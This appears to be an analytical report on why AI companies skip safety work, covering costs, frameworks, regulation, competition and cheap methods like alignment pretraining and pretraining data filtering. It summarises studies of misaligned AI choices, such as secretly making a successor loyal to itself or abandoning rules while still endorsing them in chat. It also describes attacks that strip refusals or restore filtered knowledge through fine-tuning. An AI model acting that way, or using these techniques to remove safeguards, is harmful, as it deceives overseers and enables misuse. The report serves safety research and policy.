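| Company | Elements present, out of nine | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 6 | Yes | No |
| Naver | 5 | No | No |
| Nvidia | 5 | No | Yes |
| Cohere | 4 | No | No |

Nvidia is by far the richest company in the table, but its framework has fewer of these elements than Magic's. Magic is the best evidence that a start-up can afford to write a framework, since Naver and G42 are large businesses.

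Writing a framework costs much less than carrying it out. Magic, for example, promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models, and making that promise cost it nothing at the time. A company that publishes a threshold may also later have to delay a profitable model or explain why it didn't, and its lawyers may advise against taking that risk. Some companies may therefore choose not to publish a framework, even though they could easily pay someone to write it.

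Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, and so agreed to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found no framework from Mistral. If ten people paid $150 an hour needed three months to write a thorough one, it would cost $750,000, or about 0.02% of the $3.3 billion that Mistral raised in September 2026. Mistral raised that money after the institute had finished collecting evidence, but by then it already had contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces.

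Companies with better grades also skip easy measures. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, which tells employees how to report safety concerns and how the company will protect them. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and a specification of how its models should behave. Google DeepMind had published neither by June. Companies may keep system prompts private to protect commercial secrets, but that is a weak reason to withhold a whistleblower policy.

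None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Of the steps that the top-ranked companies skipped, this would have cost the most, but a lack of money doesn't explain it either. Google could easily pay the participants in a trial like the one in Boston.

### Money and safety staff

Safety research seems to depend partly on resources. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced 114 of the 127 papers that the institute counted. But Meta, which is far richer than Anthropic, produced nine, and xAI produced none.

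xAI can't plausibly claim poverty. It won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, a hundred times the example company's yearly budget for post-training and testing. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. xAI's framework does set numerical thresholds for some risks, but nothing connects a breach to a decision about releasing the model, so one reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

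Limited resources are a more plausible explanation in Z.ai's case. It reported at least ten technical safety staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. If each cost $300,000 a year, ten would cost $3 million, or 2.9% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million. Chinese salaries are probably lower, so the share may be smaller. Z.ai did not mention any long-term alignment research by this team, which is consistent with the company's count of zero in the table of papers.

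Frontier developers' staffing is hard to compare with this because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered the survey question about the number of technical safety staff by describing their teams, without giving a number. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that everyone working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's rough estimate, but if it is close, the richest companies also put very few of their people on safety.

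Z.ai's other answers suggest it has made more effort than its D− implies. The company said it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, held a live emergency drill in the past year and kept a round-the-clock duty roster. It reported a written policy of telling regulators if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk, while OpenAI said it had no such policy. Z.ai also said it had trained its latest flagship model on potentially dangerous tasks to see how capable the model could become. It said it tested for deception and autonomy this way, but did not list biology or cyberattacks, which matter more to someone planning harm with downloaded weights. Nobody outside Z.ai has verified these answers for the index.

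### Mistral and the deployer's job

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source work. It said businesses that use its open-weight models can decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can build the safety controls their situation requires. It added that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is also a risk.

The complaint is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a provider prevents users from disabling safeguards through fine-tuning, which no developer can guarantee once anyone can download the weights. But open weights don't stop a company from publishing a framework or protecting whistleblowers. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release weights, and both received a C− for current harms. Mistral failed that domain, partly because of weak results on safety benchmarks.

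Some of Mistral's behaviour is consistent with seeing safety as its customers' job. It gives away its Shieldstral classifier and has told users who host Large 4 themselves to build their own protections. In May 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said of military customers, "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business." He argued that a defence ministry has more legitimacy than a supplier to make such choices, but accepted that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers.

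The argument that deployers should add the safeguards is much weaker for weights that anyone can download. Mistral doesn't choose who downloads them, and an attacker who runs the model at home is the deployer and won't add any controls. Mistral also runs its models for customers on its own servers, where it controls the safeguards directly.

Disbelief in the risks probably also contributes. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down risks from the most advanced models, more than the leaders of any other company in its index. A company that sincerely held this view would see little point in testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. It would still have reason to improve on ordinary safety benchmarks, so disbelief can't explain all of Mistral's results.

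### What Chinese rules require

The index may undercount safety work by Chinese companies, because they report much of it to regulators instead of the public. National rules require them to register algorithms, assess security before deployment, label AI-generated content and keep records of where training data came from. The rules also cover when a model must refuse requests. Authorities can fine violators up to 50 million yuan (roughly $7 million) or 5% of turnover, suspend their services or revoke their licences.

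Much of the detail is in technical standards such as GB/T 45654-2025, which sets out how to carry out the required security assessment. This standard is officially voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has complied with the binding rules, so companies have little choice but to follow it. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of these rules for each domain. It suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with their government in other ways.

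DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also signed safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry. The signatories agreed to assess how people might abuse their systems in high-risk settings. One of the index's experts dismissed commitments of this kind as generic.

None of the binding rules requires the kind of catastrophic-risk framework that the index assesses. A voluntary risk-management standard mentions weapons development and loss of control, but companies can ignore it without penalty. The undercounting is therefore probably larger for everyday harms and content controls than for dangerous-capability tests. This fits what outside testers found in GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious cyber requests but helped with tasks whose purpose was less clear.

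Chinese developers manage to pay for the assessments that the rules require, so they have people who can design and run tests. If they then skip an inexpensive voluntary test, the reason is more likely that nobody requires it than that they lack the means.

### Shortages that practitioners report

People who do safety work inside companies often say they lack what they need. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. Most used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and others used surveys or workshops. More than 120 found that companies gave responsible-AI work less priority than other AI development.

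Managers typically assign engineers to building the product first, which leaves few to check it. Safety staff work within schedules and budgets set by product teams, so they may have time for only a superficial test. Senior managers often resist safety work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners respond by doing more than their job requires until they burn out, while others move to better-funded work.

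More than 120 studies also found a lack of expertise, even among people whose job was responsible AI. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked results to argue that their model was fair. Training, or a colleague who understood the measures, would have helped these teams more than a bigger software budget.

The problem is worse at start-ups. Deng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, in which people at small businesses recognised the value of testing their models for bias but had little time for it because they were trying to keep the business from failing. This is the strongest evidence for inability, since these people wanted to do the work and no rich employer was refusing to fund it.

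The review is a less reliable guide to the companies in the index. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Most of the research concerns fairness, explainability and documentation, and few of the findings apply directly to tests for biological weapons or hidden aims. Practitioners also have a reason to blame their managers when their own work falls short.

### Budgets as choices

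A safety team at a large company can lack the means to do its job even though the company could double the team's budget. The team sees itself as unable to do the work because its managers have chosen not to give it more resources. The evidence from Deng and colleagues is mostly of this kind, since it shows practitioners short of money and time inside firms that had both.

Some companies could afford work that they had treated as optional, and their managers funded it once they had a reason to. In several of the studies, leaders paid for such work because they had to comply with privacy law or the EU's AI Act. In two others, managers supported work on explaining a model's decisions once customers asked for it.

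The example company's budget is tighter, but it has choices too. Adding the earlier estimates to the cost of a short safety policy gives a basic programme:

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Safety policy, one person for two weeks | $12,000 |
| Question set and agent tasks on its own model and the base model | $32,000 |
| Red-teaming by a specialist and automated auditors | $15,000 to $27,000 |
| Tests for reward hacking | $30,300 |
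| 5,000 human comparisons of answers to risky requests | $50,000 |
| Total | $139,300 to $151,300 |

The total is 7% to 8% of the $2 million budget, so lack of money would be a poor excuse for skipping everything in it. The company could fairly say that it can't afford the 634-person uplift trial.

Staff time may be harder to find than money. The programme includes about 560 hours of skilled work, or 14 weeks for one person. A smaller start-up with five engineers and enough cash for six months would use 11% of its remaining engineering time on this work, and might go bankrupt before it sold anything. Its founders could care a great deal about safety and still put the work off.

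### Competition

Competition can also make a willing company behave like an unwilling one. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model, and thorough testing would delay either release by a month. The table shows the first company's profit in millions of dollars, using invented numbers. The second company faces the same choice.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 4 |
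| Company skips the tests | 13 | 8 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by skipping the tests. Both companies therefore skip them and earn $8 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if both had tested. With a $5 million fine for skipping, a company that skipped would earn $8 million if its rival tested and $3 million if its rival also skipped. Testing would then earn more in both cases.

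Model releases come close enough together for a month of extra testing to matter. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, so that month would take up half the interval.

Frontier developers have cited competition when weakening their safety promises. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In its 2026 policy, it commits to delaying only while it believes it has a significant lead, arguing that stopping alone could be counterproductive. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

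Such arguments can be sincere or self-serving. A company that skips tests only because of competition should support rules that bind everyone, since they would let it run the tests it already wants to run. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on safety legislation and described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile. These positions can change quickly, and the institute's experts noted that OpenAI had backtracked on an Illinois bill within a month.

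A company also can't blame competition for its lack of a whistleblower policy, because such a policy doesn't delay a release or help a rival.

### Verdicts by group

Unwillingness is the best explanation for xAI. It has money, and disbelief in the risks is unlikely because its framework names both misuse and loss of control as risks and its owner, Elon Musk, supported a California AI safety bill. xAI also failed the current-harms domain, where the experts cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. A company that doubted only the catastrophic risks would still have tried to prevent this.

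Among the well-funded smaller developers, Mistral could have afforded the framework it promised in Seoul. Its failure to produce one seems to come from a mixture of disbelief and the view that safety is the customer's job. Alibaba Cloud could certainly have afforded a framework too. The absence of any legal requirement explains its lack of one better than general indifference does, since it has published some safety research and the index's experts credited it with disclosing its models' misbehaviour more openly than its peers do.

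Z.ai is the hardest of the large open-weight developers to classify. It answered the survey, reported a good deal of emergency planning and delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 over cybersecurity risk, all of which suggest some willingness. Its revenue is small enough that the most expensive tests would strain its budget, but a framework would not. Z.ai told the institute only that it had an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control, which it hadn't published because the field was still uncertain. DeepSeek's lack of a framework and survey answers suggests unwillingness, though it discloses so little that it could be doing work outsiders can't see.

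Non-profit laboratories best fit the pattern expected from a lack of means. Ai2, for example, published its safety data, test results and unflattering jailbreak scores, but left out the expensive trials. Its main backer now prefers to fund other kinds of work, so Ai2 can't simply decide to spend more.

For start-ups that retrain other firms' models, the most likely explanation is a shortage of time and expertise, made worse by competition. This conclusion is less certain because the index doesn't cover these start-ups and most of the practitioner studies predate the current models. The explanation best fits firms with a handful of engineers. A company the size of the example company can afford the basic programme, and if it still does nothing after a year, its managers have probably decided that other things matter more.

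Most individual hobbyists lack both money and training, and many rely on whatever safeguards came with the base model. People who upload "abliterated" models are an exception, because they know how to change a model's refusal behavior and use that skill to remove it.

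## Cheaper methods and shared services

Many start-ups lack the time and expertise for safety work, but they could use methods that require less of both or rely on something another organisation has already built. An older theory from management research may explain why access to published papers isn't enough.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows, and that companies often build it as a by-product of their own research. They cited an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal.

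Hiring specialists or consultants helps less than one might expect, because much of the knowledge they need is specific to the company and takes time to learn. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer recognises which new findings matter and so sees no reason to invest again.

A simple way to write the idea is

gain = a × P

where P is the value of everything published and a is the share that a company can absorb. Suppose P is 100, a frontier developer absorbs 80% and a start-up absorbs 10% (all invented numbers). The frontier developer gains 80 and the start-up gains 10. If researchers publish twice as much, the start-up gains 20, but the gap between the two companies also doubles. Raising the start-up's share to 30% would help it more than doubling the number of papers.

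Publishing a safety method may therefore help rival frontier developers most, except when people can use the knowledge without special expertise. In that case, Cohen and Levinthal expect a company's own research to make no difference. A downloadable classifier is close to this kind of knowledge, unlike a paper on PPO. The theory also gives the example company a reason to do a little safety research itself. Having one engineer spend two weeks a year repeating a published experiment would cost $12,000 at $150 an hour.

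### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

One inexpensive method is to change the text a model is trained on before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up habits from the descriptions of AI in that text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one version, they added 5.5 billion tokens of model-written documents about AI systems that face a high-stakes choice and behave well. The documents imitate news articles, research papers, science fiction and other forms, and many explain why the AI rejected the worse option.

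The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each offering two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The team had generated documents matching only some of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
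|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is better evidence because those models had not been trained on stories built around the test questions. The benefit also remained after post-training with Olmo 3's public data. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on aligned stories chose it 9% of the time.

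The added text lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45%, and the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%. Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $80,000 at $4 an hour.

A company with an existing base model can add the stories late. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them aligned stories and half ordinary text. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on stories throughout. Average capability fell by two points instead of four. The same step would use about 130 chip-hours and cost the example company about $530, and the stories are free to download. However, the company would have to start from the base version of its model and do all the post-training itself.

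Later tests weaken the case for doing this. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests midtraining, a late stage of training a base model before post-training, using 340 million tokens of the same stories and a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on aligned stories and another on misaligned ones, then taught both to reason. The copies still differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' questions, but not consistently in realistic conversations. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, their average scores didn't differ significantly from those of a model trained on neither set of stories. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on misaligned stories did better. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model.

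Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small amount of contrary training can reverse the effect of alignment midtraining. In their fictional task, a model sends out trading ships and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, and 8,192 further examples in which both motives led to the same choice, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of those examples favoured profit instead, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a company that tested it only through chat would miss the change.

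Other experiments are more encouraging. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports substantially less misaligned behaviour in agents after training models on documents that discuss a specification of how they should behave. The example company could try either kind of text for a few hundred dollars, but it would also need to test the finished model on realistic tasks, which costs far more than the training.

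### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works the other way, by taking text out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build a model that had never learned about biological threats, so that anyone who downloaded it would have little to unlock. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for listed terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model has extracted from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% pass at this stage, at very little cost.
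2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges relevant to biological threats. The team trained it on 198,184 documents, some of them labelled by experts.

The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every document that fails the first stage. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

They estimate that the classifier's work took 0.83% of the calculations used in training, but its share of chip time was larger. Filtering occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is 14% of the 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues report for training a model of the same size on as much text. At $4 an hour, the filtering would cost only $11,500. Filtering time depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model, so for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, the share would fall to about 3%.

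The filtered models still had little knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added in post-training within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't give the models that knowledge either. This matters to companies that retrain other firms' models, because the same kind of training can remove the refusal behavior of the original model.

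A determined attacker can afford the computing time. The longest attack took 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost about $180 at Nebius's October rate. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to obtain. The biology dataset they used for the attack belongs to a larger set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the team put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of such material, stopped them from doing so. But fine-tuning the model and also supplying the text defeated every defence the team tried.

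In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model to predict medical text badly while it learned everything else. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore its medical knowledge as with filtering alone. They tested this at one billion parameters. The model would be a poor choice for a clinic because it knows so little medicine.

The example company can't filter the training data for a base model that another developer has already trained. That developer has to do it, and the company can choose a filtered model only if a good one exists. Some developers of biological models filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants. Researchers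 don't yet know whether filtering protects such models as durably as it protects language models.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, and earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

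Filtering training data is poorly suited to cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. To fix a memory error, a programmer has to understand how it lets an intruder in, and removing every text that explains such errors would make a coding model worse at programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the value of filtering for cybersecurity as an open question.

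Tencent's removal of hacking material from Hy4's training data may also offer less lasting protection than a similar filter for biology, because hacking skill may be easier to restore. A program can check whether an attack on a computer worked, which it can't do in the same way for a laboratory procedure. An attacker can therefore train a model by trial and error on hacking puzzles, much as OpenAI did in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

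### Work that others could do

Some safety work will remain too expensive or specialised for a small company. Open recipes and ready-made interpretability tools already spread part of the cost, and other arrangements could spread more of it.

| Arrangement | Status | Who pays | Barrier removed | Barrier left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-trained classifiers | In use | The developer that releases them; users pay to run them | Collecting data and training | Choosing settings and handling errors |
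| Analog models | Proposed | Frontier developers | Lack of access to a close relative of a frontier model | Skill, and the difference in size |
| Frontier judges for safety training | Would need clearer terms | Users or frontier developers | Legal doubt | Dependence on the provider |
| Pooled testing | Free tools exist; joint trials are an idea | Governments, donors or members | Fixed cost of tests | Acting on the results |
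| Public funding of safer open-weight models | Exists on a small scale | Taxpayers | Cost of pretraining | Persuading companies to use the model |

### Ready-trained classifiers

Ai2's WildGuard and Mistral's Shieldstral are available to download. Renting an H100 for a year to run Shieldstral would cost $35,000, or 1.8% of the example company's budget. The classifier needs only a fifth of that chip's memory, so a cheaper chip would be enough.

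A classifier that does well on a benchmark can still annoy customers because, as with automated audits, false alarms can outnumber real cases when harm is rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged a hypothetical 2% of harmless messages, every 100,000 harmless messages would produce about 2,000 false alarms. The company has to decide whether to block flagged messages, send them to a person or raise the threshold and miss more harm. To make that decision, it needs someone who understands both the classifier and the customers. Cohen and Levinthal thought a company couldn't simply buy this kind of knowledge.

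Sharing a classifier also lowers costs for attackers. If finding a way past one classifier takes $20,000 of work, attacking 50 companies costs $1 million when each uses a different classifier, but only $20,000, or $400 per company, when they all use the same one. A single repair can also protect every company that installs it.

### Small relatives of frontier models

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law requiring frontier developers to release a small "analog" of each leading model within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters and would be trained on the same data and on the original's output. A permissive licence would let researchers test safety methods on the analog and then apply them to the larger model. If the original had a trillion parameters, the analog would have 5 to 50 billion, so the example company could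 build its product on one.

One estimate puts the cost of an eight-billion-parameter analog at about $93,000, including 5,700 chip-hours to train it from scratch. The chip-hour figure looks too low, because Tice and colleagues' smaller models took 20,000 hours each on 550 billion tokens. Assuming a frontier developer's training data comes to 15 trillion tokens, one pass through it would take about 500,000 chip-hours, or $2 million at $4 an hour, which the developer could still easily afford.

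There is little evidence that safety methods carry over from small models to large ones at the sizes proposed. Upadhyay and colleagues describe experiments in which a steering vector, a change to a model's activations, also worked in a larger model. In one experiment, a vector found in a model with 0.5 billion parameters removed a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The larger model in these experiments was at most eight times the size of the smaller, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect on the behaviour of a four-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried, though it did affect larger models. A researcher who tested only the small model would have wrongly concluded that midtraining doesn't affect the larger ones either.

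Frontier developers would also object on commercial grounds, since a good analog gives competitors some of what the developers paid to build. Upadhyay and colleagues rely on the size limit to keep the analog from replacing the original. A tighter limit would protect the developer better but make the analog less useful for safety research.

### Frontier judges for safety labels

Frontier developers could state in their terms that customers may use their models to label safety data, even when training a competing product. This would remove the legal doubt described earlier. At less than a cent per label, giving 50,000 labels to each of 1,000 companies would cost under $500,000.

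A provider would have trouble telling safety labels from other labels, because customers could submit ordinary answers and use the judge's choices to improve their product. Customers would depend on a rival that could withdraw the service or change the judge. They would also share the judge's mistakes. If it favoured polite answers to dangerous requests, for example, 1,000 companies could train the same fault into their models.

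### Pooled testing

Small developers could pay for tests together, especially when they build on the same base model. If 50 companies split the $2.3 million paid to participants in the 634-person uplift trial, each would owe $46,000, or 2.3% of the example company's budget. A joint body could also hold restricted biology questions, so that each company wouldn't have to convince the questions' owners that it can keep them secure.

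Parts of a shared testing system exist. AISI gives away its testing software, and RAND and METR plan to share tests that donors fund. But testing a base model is little help in judging a copy that a company has further trained on biology papers. A company that receives a bad result also needs people who can work out what to change.

The body's independence would depend on its funding. If members paid for it, they could press for easier tests, and companies that refused to join would still benefit from any results it published. Public money would reduce both problems. Even an independent body could miss a danger, and if it used the same poorly designed test on 50 models, it might clear them all.

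### Publicly funded base models

Governments already pay for some open-weight models, including the Swiss and South Korean ones. They also support research on the methods above. AISI staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, and both that project and the one by Tice and colleagues used Isambard, a British public supercomputer. A government could support both models and methods by paying for a strong base model with filtered biology data. If costs rose in proportion to the amount of text, filtering ten trillion tokens would cost about $210,000. Adding aligned stories, a $530 step, could wait until there is better evidence.

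Companies would still have to choose the public model over stronger ones, and attackers could keep using the unfiltered models already online. The public model would therefore do more to prevent accidental harm by its users than to stop someone looking for dangerous help.

A government can use the same methods that remove virology from a model to remove a massacre from its history. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, and notes that simple keyword filters can already remove specific facts and historical events. Altering a public dataset could also affect other models trained on it by developers who don't know about the change. Publishing the list of filtered terms and a description of what was removed would let outsiders check for such changes. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they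 had filtered out, because the collection could help an attacker.
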